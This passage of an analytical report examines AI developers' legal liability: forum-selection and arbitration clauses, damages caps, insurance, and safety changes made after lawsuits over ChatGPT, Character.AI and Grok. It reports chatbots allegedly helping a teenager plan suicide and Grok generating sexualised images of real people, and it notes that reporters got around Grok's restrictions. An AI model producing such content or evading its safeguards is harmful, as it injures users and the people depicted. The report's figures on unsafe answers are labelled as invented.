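|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI) | British Columbia | Federal court, California | British Columbia should hear the cases | No forum ruling |
| *Carrier* (OpenAI) | Canada | State court, California | No known objection | No known forum ruling |
| *Gavalas* (Google) | Florida | Federal court, California | No known objection | No known forum ruling |
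| *Lyons* (OpenAI) | Connecticut | Federal court, California | Dispute over an overlapping state case | Federal suit may continue |
| *Askins* (OpenAI) | Florida | Federal court, Florida | No known objection | No known forum ruling |
| *Raine* (OpenAI) | California | State court, California | No known objection | No known forum ruling |
| *Toronto Star* (OpenAI; copyright) | Canada | Ontario | An American court should hear the case | OpenAI lost, and lost again on appeal |
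| *Clare* (Meta; copyright) | Canada | Federal Court of Canada | The copying took place in the United States | Claim struck out |

No court has yet decided whether any of the injury cases in the table should be tried where the harm occurred or where the firm is based. The cases also cannot show how often foreign victims succeed in California, because court records leave out people who could not find a lawyer or who settled before suing. The amounts that plaintiffs demand reveal little about what OpenAI expects to pay. A private settlement would also be hard to interpret, since the sum could reflect OpenAI's wish to avoid a public trial as much as the damages it feared in either court.

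## What AI companies' contracts, insurance and filings reveal

OpenAI has asked a judge to move the Tumbler Ridge cases out of San Francisco, although its own *Terms of Use* (2026) send most user disputes that aren't arbitrated to that city's courts. The terms apply California law and send most disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. People who have never used ChatGPT haven't accepted these terms, so the contract affects what OpenAI owes its users much more than what it owes bystanders.

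### What users and businesses agree to

The table also draws on Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*, and on the general terms that Google adopted in May 2024. ConductAtlas, which tracks online contracts, is the source for which court hears Anthropic's consumer disputes. "Europe" means the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. Where a limit has two amounts, the higher one applies.

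| Customer | Law | Where disputes go | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: consumers outside Europe | California | Arbitration, or San Francisco courts for users who opt out | $100 or 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic: consumers | California | San Francisco courts | $100 or six months' fees |
| Anthropic: businesses in Europe | Ireland | Arbitration in Dublin | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic: businesses elsewhere | California | Arbitration in San Francisco | 12 months' fees |
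| Google: American consumers | California | Courts in Santa Clara County | $200 or 12 months' fees |

If these limits applied in full, a free ChatGPT user with a $10 million injury could recover $100, and one who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover $240.

OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Those who don't can still sue in small claims court, but they otherwise give up the right to a jury trial and cannot join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, one arbitrator hears up to 50 of them together. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's business customers must also go to arbitration and can recover at most 12 months' fees.

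xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requires users to sue in the federal court for northern Texas or in state courts in two Texas counties. It does not restrict itself in the same way. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets xAI sue users in their own countries. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's 2025 terms applied the law of mainland China and sent disputes to the courts where its Hangzhou company is registered.

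OpenAI has separate terms for consumers in Europe, and Google lets European consumers use their own courts and law. The law gives developers little choice. Under the Brussels I Regulation, a clause accepted before a dispute cannot take away a consumer's right to bring a contract claim in her home courts. The new Product Liability Directive overrides any contract term that limits a developer's liability under the directive, and British law forbids businesses to limit their liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. A developer's contract can therefore reduce what it owes an injured Canadian by more than what it owes an injured French user.

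### Which limits courts enforce

Even in California, a court would probably not always hold a seriously injured consumer to a $100 limit. A state statute voids contracts that excuse a party's own fraud, deliberate harm or violation of the law. In 2025, the California Supreme Court held that the statute also voids clauses that merely limit damages for deliberate harm. In a 2007 case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city's summer camp, it held that the camp's release could not cover gross negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), it rejected a hospital's release of ordinary negligence because patients needed treatment and could not bargain over the terms.

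Companies generally cannot use a contract to avoid strict product liability for a consumer's bodily injury, which gives developers another reason to argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. Contractual limits on damages are most likely to hold for financial losses caused by ordinary carelessness, such as a small company's lost sales after a chatbot's mistake. Arbitration clauses are harder to escape, because a federal statute requires courts to enforce most of them. An arbitrator can still award full damages, but arbitration removes the developer's risk of facing an angry jury.

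California lets people under 18 cancel most contracts, so AI developers may be unable to enforce their terms against teenage users. OpenAI nevertheless cited its terms in its defence in the *Raine* case, including the rule that minors need a parent's permission and the warning that people use ChatGPT's output at their own risk. When a user dies, California courts usually don't require relatives to arbitrate their own wrongful death claims. But if the user validly waived the right to sue for negligence, that waiver can defeat the relatives' claims.

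A company might also try to apply its arbitration clause to a bystander who happens to be a customer. In 2024, Disney argued that a man whose wife had died after eating at a restaurant on its Florida property had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after public criticism. OpenAI's clause covers any claim relating to its services, so OpenAI could make a similar argument against a shooting victim who had a ChatGPT account.

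A Canadian court has read such a clause more narrowly. *B.C. Court of Appeal rules forum selection clause doesn't apply* (Singh, 2025) describes a user's defamation suit against the social network X. X's terms then required disputes about its services to follow California law. The judges decided that X's forum-selection clause did not cover harm from other people reading defamatory posts about the user. By that reasoning, someone with a chatbot account could still sue at home over what the chatbot told somebody else about her.

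### How a business contract moves the cost

Contracts between companies can also determine who finally pays an injured bystander. Suppose the clinic in the first section pays $50,000 a year for the drug-dosing system, under terms like Anthropic's. If the injured patient wins $10 million from the clinic, the clinic can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. The limit applies even if the developer was negligent or the product was defective.

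If the patient sues the developer instead, the limit does not bind her. But under Anthropic's terms, a business customer must cover third-party claims that arise from data it supplied or from use that broke Anthropic's rules, and the limit of 12 months' fees does not apply to this obligation. If the clinic had broken those rules, it might have to reimburse the developer for the entire $10 million. The customer does not have to cover any part of a claim that arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or violation of the law.

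The clinic's promise protects the developer only up to what the clinic can pay. If the clinic has $1 million, the developer bears the other $9 million and so keeps most of its reason to prevent the injury. A promise from a large, well-insured hospital group would leave the developer with much less reason to prevent it. Anthropic makes a promise in return, but it covers intellectual property claims, such as copyright, not patients' injuries.

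### Whether users can bargain over the court

The law professors Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein made a general case for enforcing these clauses in *The Law Market* (2009). They argued that letting people and companies choose their law and court by contract helps them avoid slow courts and wasteful rules, and gives legislators a reason to improve laws that businesses are abandoning. In their view, a company whose choice was bad for its customers would have to offer them something in return. They would still let a legislature expressly ban clauses it considered harmful, as the AI LEAD Act would do for some terms.

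The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar argument about prices in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991). A passenger from Washington state slipped on a ship off Mexico and sued at home, although her ticket required lawsuits to be filed in Florida. The Court enforced the clause, partly because it presumed that the company's savings lowered passengers' fares.

Very few customers read such terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) followed people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Ignoring it can be sensible. If a chatbot gives each user a one-in-10-million chance of a $10 million injury each year, the expected harm is $1 per user. A term that removed all compensation would therefore cost a user at most $1 a year, which is not worth ten minutes of reading. But for 100 million users, the expected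 harm is $100 million a year, and the developer's decision about safety depends on that total.

O'Hara and Ribstein's argument therefore works best for large business customers, the group against which Klerman would also enforce these clauses.

### Ashley St. Clair and xAI

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She told Fortune (2026) that users of X, which Musk also owns, had been using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn pictures from her profile into sexual images. Her claims include defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). xAI responded by suing her in Texas, saying she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York.

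X had switched its own clause from California to Texas in November 2024, soon after moving its headquarters to Bastrop, near Austin. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) described the move to Texas as natural but the choice of courts as surprising. Bastrop is outside the northern federal district that the clause names. Goldman, the law professor who criticised the *Briskin* decision, told KQED that the choice of courts was a form of judge shopping.

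St. Clair had not asked Grok to make the images. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* describes xAI's argument that she still accepted its terms by asking Grok to delete the images. xAI had updated those terms the day after she told the company she intended to sue. If courts widely accepted this argument, victims could lose their choice of court by asking a chatbot to delete images of them.

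In January the New York judge asked why the case should not go to Texas and refused to restrict Grok immediately (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). On 23 June the court enforced the clause. St. Clair had conceded that she saw the terms (PPC Land, *xAI loses Texas venue bid*, 2026), so the ruling is weaker support for binding victims who never noticed them. In July the judge declined to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

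St. Clair called xAI's separate Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that in August the company asked the Texas court to let the suit proceed. Such a claim can discourage victims from suing in another court, because a company may recover its legal costs as damages.

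Unlike most transfers between federal courts, the move could also change the law that governs her damages. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for plaintiffs who sue in breach of a valid forum-selection clause, so the Texas court would use Texas's choice-of-law rules. If a victim had $20,000 in financial losses and $1 million in non-financial ones, Texas would normally limit her punitive damages to $790,000, with exceptions for some serious crimes. New York has no fixed cap, and an award of nine times her compensation would be about $9.2 million. A Texas judge could still apply New York law if New York had the closest connection to the issue.

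### When xAI's clause failed

In August 2026, a federal judge in San Jose refused to move another case to Texas. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, accused xAI of passing Grok users' private questions to other companies. He objected only to how xAI had presented the clause, not to its content. The notice on the sign-up page was in grey type at the bottom of a black screen, below four sign-up buttons and a line for existing users. On the chat screen, it was far below the box where users typed, and the links were not underlined. The judge found that Skaggs had not agreed to either version of the terms.

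Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, thinks the problems would be trivial to fix. He is probably right, so the decision protects users only temporarily. In one of the earlier cases that X won, the links were blue and between the buttons, and the judge also noted that the user later bought a premium account. Goldman (2025), in *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld*, doubted that even that notice was clear enough and pointed out that the user had no lawyer. A company that sued X over AI agents had its case moved from California to Texas because it could not show "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).

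A proposed class action in the same San Jose court shows the difference between users and bystanders. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes four people who say Grok made sexual images of them without their consent. xAI argued that three of them had clicked "Got it" on notices about X's new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that the company had changed the terms during the lawsuit and had no screenshots of the sign-up pages. One plaintiff joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind him to later changes.

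The fourth, a woman whose father allegedly used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her, is not alleged to be an X user. On 28 September the judge declined to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Courts disagree about whether a company can keep changing its terms. In August 2026, a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a rent-payment website's terms because the company could change the clause at any time without telling tenants. The court applied Maryland law, so courts in California or Texas might decide differently.

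A forum-selection clause can also bind the company that wrote it. X and its affiliates sued the media watchdog Media Matters in several countries, although X's earlier terms had named San Francisco as the forum. A California judge ordered them to stop the foreign litigation and refused to suspend that order during X's appeal, in a ruling published by Courthouse News (2025). xAI's newer clause would avoid this problem by letting the company sue users in their own countries.

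xAI has also used its terms against someone accused of abuse. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had broken them by making child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026). Such a suit may deter other users, but few individuals could reimburse a developer for a large judgment.

### Where insurance applies

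Liability insurance can turn differences between courts into a yearly cost that a developer pays before anyone is hurt. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $8 million a year for claims in American courts and $2 million for claims elsewhere, and adds 25% for its own costs. The premium is $12.5 million. If a safety measure halved the harm and the insurer cut the premium in proportion, the developer would save $6.25 million a year, $5 million of it from American claims. If the insurer could not tell whether the measure worked, the developer might not save anything until claims had been lower for several years.

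Many policies also cover only claims brought in certain countries. The standard American general liability policy covers injuries anywhere in the world from products made or sold in the United States or Canada, but only if the injured person sues in one of those countries or the insurer agrees to a settlement. The insurer might therefore pay if the patient harmed by the drug-dosing system sued in California, but if the developer persuaded the judge that she should sue in her home country instead, the developer might have to pay the foreign judgment itself. Large companies can buy extra cover for foreign suits. Insurers selling policies outside North America often exclude claims in American courts or charge more to cover them.

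Insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude liabilities linked to AI. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while another removes it only for harms such as defamation.

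An insurance exclusion leaves more of the company's own money at risk. This gives a developer with billions in assets a stronger reason to prevent injuries, but a small company selling a medical chatbot may have too little money to pay a judgment. Its customers could demand that it buy specialist insurance.

Specialist insurers tend to ask for evidence about the system itself. Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, examines a model before covering it. Armilla, which sells cover backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, checks whether a system has become worse since the policy began. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time at first and 85% later, the policy might pay for the resulting losses. The policy would give less protection against a danger present from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to a safety standard with regular testing and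 outside audits. These conditions could improve safety in every country if they concern the model, but they mostly apply to businesses that build products with AI rather than to the largest developers.

The largest developers may have to pay most big claims themselves. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. The families' lawyer said the first seven Tumbler Ridge suits would probably seek $1 billion, more than three times the $300 million figure. If these reports are right, large awards would cost OpenAI its own money, so differences between courts would directly affect its incentives.

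### What companies tell investors

Companies publicly traded in the United States must tell investors about their main risks. Microsoft warned in its annual report for the year to June 2023 that failures of AI systems could lead to legal liability, and it named the European Union's proposed AI legislation. This shows that Microsoft's lawyers were tracking European law, but it doesn't show that the company expected larger damages in Europe than in America or had changed a product as a result.

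Such warnings are weak evidence of what managers expect, because listing a risk has legal benefits. Federal law protects many forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the company includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, such as the one Anthropic filed for in October 2026. But a company can be liable to investors for leaving an important risk out of its offering documents, even if the omission was innocent, so it has good reason to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

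The money a company sets aside for lawsuits is more informative, but it can understate the company's exposure. American accounting rules require a reserve only when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. A developer with a 30% chance of losing a $100 million case has an exposure of $30 million, but would normally reserve nothing. If the loss is reasonably possible and large enough to matter to investors, the company must disclose it and either estimate the amount or say that it cannot.

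## What AI companies changed after being sued, and for whom

Chatbot companies have announced new safety measures soon after several lawsuits over deaths and injuries, and most of these applied to users everywhere. It is hard to show that the lawsuits caused the measures, because some of the work had begun before anyone sued, and regulators, legislators and journalists were often pressing the same company at the same time.

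### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

In 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said its reviewers could report users to the police if they judged them to be an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. When OpenAI closed the shooter's account that June, it decided the case did not meet its threshold for reporting.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The Logic reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would step in if changes did not come very quickly.

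Two days later, OpenAI's O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" and made its criteria for reporting users more flexible. Staff could now report a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts.

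The first Tumbler Ridge suit came on 9 March, eleven days after the letter, so it did not cause these changes. OpenAI may have acted partly because it expected lawsuits. If it changed its criteria before the shooting, it cannot have been anticipating Tumbler Ridge claims, but suits over other deaths were already pending. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the change and got no answer.

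The date OpenAI changed its criteria could matter in court, because US federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence but can allow evidence of one made before it. If OpenAI made the change in late 2025, the plaintiffs could ask why it did not recheck accounts it had recently closed under the old criteria. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said the company would recheck such cases, but that OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit.

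The new referral criteria apply company-wide, while the police contacts are specific to Canada. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the day before seven families sued in San Francisco, describes the criteria without limiting them to any country. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to the town a few days earlier, but the post did not mention the shooting, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

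OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October, eight weeks after thirty more people sued. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence. Teenagers will no longer get practical details about weapons or security systems, even if their questions seem innocent. OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

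OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which works out to roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter or say which countries the referrals concerned. Without earlier figures, we cannot tell whether referrals rose after the shooting or the lawsuits.

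At least one referral concerned someone in Brazil, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only the man's side of the conversation. The case suggests that the referral rule may benefit people far from Canada and California, but also that mistaken referrals could have serious consequences. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) called for more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

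OpenAI has not published the cost of these measures, and some doubt that it has done enough. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the company never delivered promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are those who make money from them.

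### Parental controls and the Raine case

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their 16-year-old son plan his suicide. The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Engineers can't design such safeguards in a day, so OpenAI must have had at least some of these plans before the suit.

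A week later, OpenAI previewed its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It promised parental controls within a month and said it would soon route some conversations with distressed users to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. It said it had started building features for families earlier that year.

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. They were available to all ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the German version of its announcement. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, block its use at certain hours and turn off features such as memory. If trained reviewers see signs that a teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents. These protections don't help a teenager whose family never links the accounts.

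OpenAI began using age prediction on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The system estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies restrictions automatically, without parents having to act. EU users had to wait a few more weeks because of "regional requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. In July 2026 the company began telling parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity, and in August it launched ChatGPT for Teens (GigaLaw, *OpenAI Announces 'ChatGPT for Teens' with Safety Protections*).

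Some of these changes resemble what the Raines had asked the court to order, which included parental controls and age verification. OpenAI introduced parental controls and a weaker form of age verification that estimates most users' ages instead of checking them. This is some evidence that the suit influenced the company, but many child safety campaigners wanted the same measures.

AI companies also faced strong pressure from government officials. OpenAI said the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped inform its approach to parental controls. Both were then reviewing its restructuring plan, which gave them unusual influence over the company. In early September they wrote to OpenAI about users' deaths. Later that month the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affected children.

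*OpenAI, Meta vow to fix AI chatbots for distressed teens* reports that Meta, which was not a defendant in the Raine case, announced its own limits on discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers at about the same time. Reuters had recently revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's response shows that a company can make such changes without being the defendant, although the Raine suit may also have warned Meta about its own liability.

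OpenAI also had a commercial reason to predict users' ages. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, had said she expected an "adult mode" to launch in early 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). To offer mature content to adults, OpenAI would need a way to keep children out even if no one sued.

### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI is a service on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida on 22 October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company announced changes that day to make its models safer for minors, along with a notice after an hour of use and a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline.

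On 12 December, three days after two Texas families sued, the company announced a separate model for users under 18, which it said it had been developing over the past month. The work therefore seems to have begun after Garcia's suit but before the Texas one, so the model is one of the better examples of a safety measure that a lawsuit might have prompted.

The largest change came about a year after Garcia sued. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said that by 25 November it would stop letting anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. The announcement did not limit the ban to the United States. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected some of them to leave. Many teenage users did not want the ban, so demand from them does not explain it.

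Lawsuits are a plausible part of the explanation. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed, and more families sued in September. But the FTC's inquiry also covered Character.AI, California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

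In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and families in other states. They did not disclose the terms. The ban was already in force, so the settlement did not cause it, though Character.AI may have expected the ban to help in negotiations.

### Grok and sexualised images

xAI's main restrictions on sexualised images came before Ashley St. Clair sued. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs posted on X. On 9 January the company limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X said it had stopped that account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users. It also blocked the creation of such images in places where they were illegal.

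St. Clair sued the next day, but she had already told the company that she intended to, so fear of liability may have been one reason for the restrictions. Governments were putting more pressure on the company than she was. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The restrictions were incomplete, and Reuters journalists still got Grok to make sexualised images of people several weeks later.

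### Company-wide and local measures

The table compares the main changes with the dates of the most closely related lawsuits.

| Change | Timing | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: broader criteria for police referrals | Announced 11 days before the first Tumbler Ridge suit | No country limit |
| OpenAI: less detail about past attacks | Announced 8 weeks after the September suits | All users |
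| OpenAI: parental controls | 34 days after the Raine suit | All users |
| OpenAI: age prediction | 21 weeks after the Raine suit | Worldwide, but later in the EU |
| Character.AI: ban on open-ended chats for minors | Announced about a year after Garcia's suit | No country limit |
| xAI: block on editing photographs | The day before St. Clair's suit | All users of Grok's account on X |
| xAI: block on generating revealing images | The day before St. Clair's suit | Only where such images are illegal |

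Most of these measures apply company-wide, even though North Americans brought most of the suits. A company that has changed its model or its rules for reviewing accounts can usually extend the change to other countries at little extra cost. It can still treat countries differently, as xAI did when it blocked some images only where they were illegal.

Italy's regulators have obtained much more local changes. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. When it returned, people with Italian internet addresses had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's permission, according to The Next Web (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI also gave users across the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.

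Italians still face stricter age checks than most users. They must verify their age with a selfie, an identity document or both, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, and OpenAI has deactivated the accounts of those who missed the deadline. Where the law does not require verification, the company mostly relies on age prediction.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, obtained local changes from DeepSeek as well. The Chinese company agreed to make its first country-specific chatbot, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). In April 2026 the authority announced that DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and a service called NOVA AI had added permanent warnings in Italian that their chatbots can make things up. DeepSeek also promised to invest in technology that reduces such errors (AGCM, 2026). That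 investment could help users everywhere if it improves the underlying model.

One reason for the difference is that an Italian regulator protects people in Italy and can specify what a company must do for them. A company that has to pay damages, by contrast, decides for itself how to prevent the next injury, and a company-wide measure may be the simplest way. The difference may also have other causes, because warnings and identity checks are easy to confine to one country, and most of the lawsuits were in the companies' home country, where they also have many users.

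### Withholding features, leaving markets and keeping fewer records

Liability can also lead a company to withhold something useful. In December 2024, for example, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had considered suing OpenAI for defamation. The filter also kept users outside Australia from getting answers about him or anyone else with the same name. It let OpenAI avoid repeating the false claim without having to make the model more accurate.

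The October 2026 limits on information about past attacks may have a similar drawback. They apply regardless of why a user is asking, even when the information is available elsewhere, so a historian or a school safety officer will get less help. Character.AI's ban took its main service away from teenagers who used it safely as well as from those at risk.

AI companies' best-known departures from a market followed regulators' orders rather than damages awards. OpenAI left Italy temporarily in 2023. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) describes the Italian data protection authority's January 2025 order that DeepSeek block users there. A regulator can order a company to stop serving a country immediately, whereas damages build up case by case and the company can keep operating while it appeals.

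A company worried about lawsuits might also keep fewer records. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' internal chats for an antitrust case. Google had automatically deleted many of them after 24 hours. The case did not concern AI safety, but it shows that a large AI developer's record-keeping can leave its opponents with less evidence.

OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, The Canadian Press reported in October 2026. Resisting disclosure does not mean the company keeps fewer records. It has also promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, although it will choose which figures to include.

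Ramakrishnan is concerned that liability can discourage companies from investigating risks. Current and former Meta employees alleged a similar problem in September 2025, when they gave the US Congress documents that they said showed company lawyers blocking or altering research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. A chatbot developer could have the same motive to avoid studying how its model affects children.

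The Tumbler Ridge cases could give OpenAI a financial reason not to review flagged accounts if a court defines its duty too narrowly. Suppose one flagged user a year will commit an attack that causes $100 million of harm, and human reviewers have a 50% chance of recognising the danger and preventing it. If a company is liable only when its staff reviewed the account and missed the danger, it can expect to pay $50 million a year in damages if it reviews flagged accounts and nothing if it ignores them. If its duty begins when the automated system flags an account, it can expect to pay $50 million if it reviews them and $100 million if it ignores them. The second rule gives the company a financial reason to review flagged accounts, though it might respond by making its automated system flag fewer.

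The rules of evidence could also discourage quick improvements. Since a 1974 decision by the state's highest court, California's state courts have let plaintiffs in strict product liability cases tell the jury about later safety changes. The Raines could try to use OpenAI's new parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible. The 1974 court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would forgo improvements and risk many more lawsuits just to keep such evidence from a jury. OpenAI's release of parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued is consistent with that view.

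### How researchers could isolate the effect of liability

A lawsuit over a death usually brings publicity and political attention along with the threat of damages. To isolate the effect of damages, researchers need an event that changes what a company expects to pay without revealing a new tragedy. A ruling on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police would be a better test than the filing date, because the public already knows about the shooting.

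Researchers could study company-wide measures by sending the same test conversations to several chatbots every week, starting long before the ruling, and counting unsafe answers. Comparing users in different countries would not work for these measures. Researchers would compare a topic the ruling affects, such as violence, with one it doesn't, such as medical advice. They would also need a developer the ruling affects less for comparison, perhaps a foreign company with few assets in the United States. The figures in this table are invented.

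| Developer and topic | Unsafe answers before the ruling | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| More affected by the ruling: violence | 8% | 4% |
| More affected by the ruling: medical advice | 8% | 6% |
| Less affected by the ruling: violence | 8% | 7% |
| Less affected by the ruling: medical advice | 8% | 7% |

At the more affected developer, the rate of unsafe answers about violence fell by two percentage points more than the rate for medicine. At the other developer, both rates fell by the same amount, so the ruling's estimated effect is a reduction of two percentage points. This estimate accounts for a developer's general progress by comparing topics, and for industry-wide pressure to deal with violence by comparing developers.

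A single ruling would not be convincing evidence, because there are few large developers and news coverage alone could put pressure on the one that was sued. Researchers would need to repeat the test over many rulings, including some that reduced liability. If safety work responds to expected damages, it should grow more slowly or shrink after rulings that reduce liability.

Researchers could also make use of the fact that federal courts assign many new cases to judges at random. If some judges are much more likely than others to keep foreign victims' claims, they could compare developers whose cases went to each kind of judge. Because of the random assignment, the developers would be unlikely to differ systematically in other ways. But courts usually give related suits to one judge, so the 41 Tumbler Ridge suits would count as a single observation, and collecting enough cases could take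 years.

Internal documents could provide more direct evidence sooner. A company's emails might show that a budget request for a safety team cited expected damages, or that managers canceled a study because of a lawyer's advice. Plaintiffs can demand some of these documents, but companies can often withhold legal advice, and many cases settle before the rest become public.
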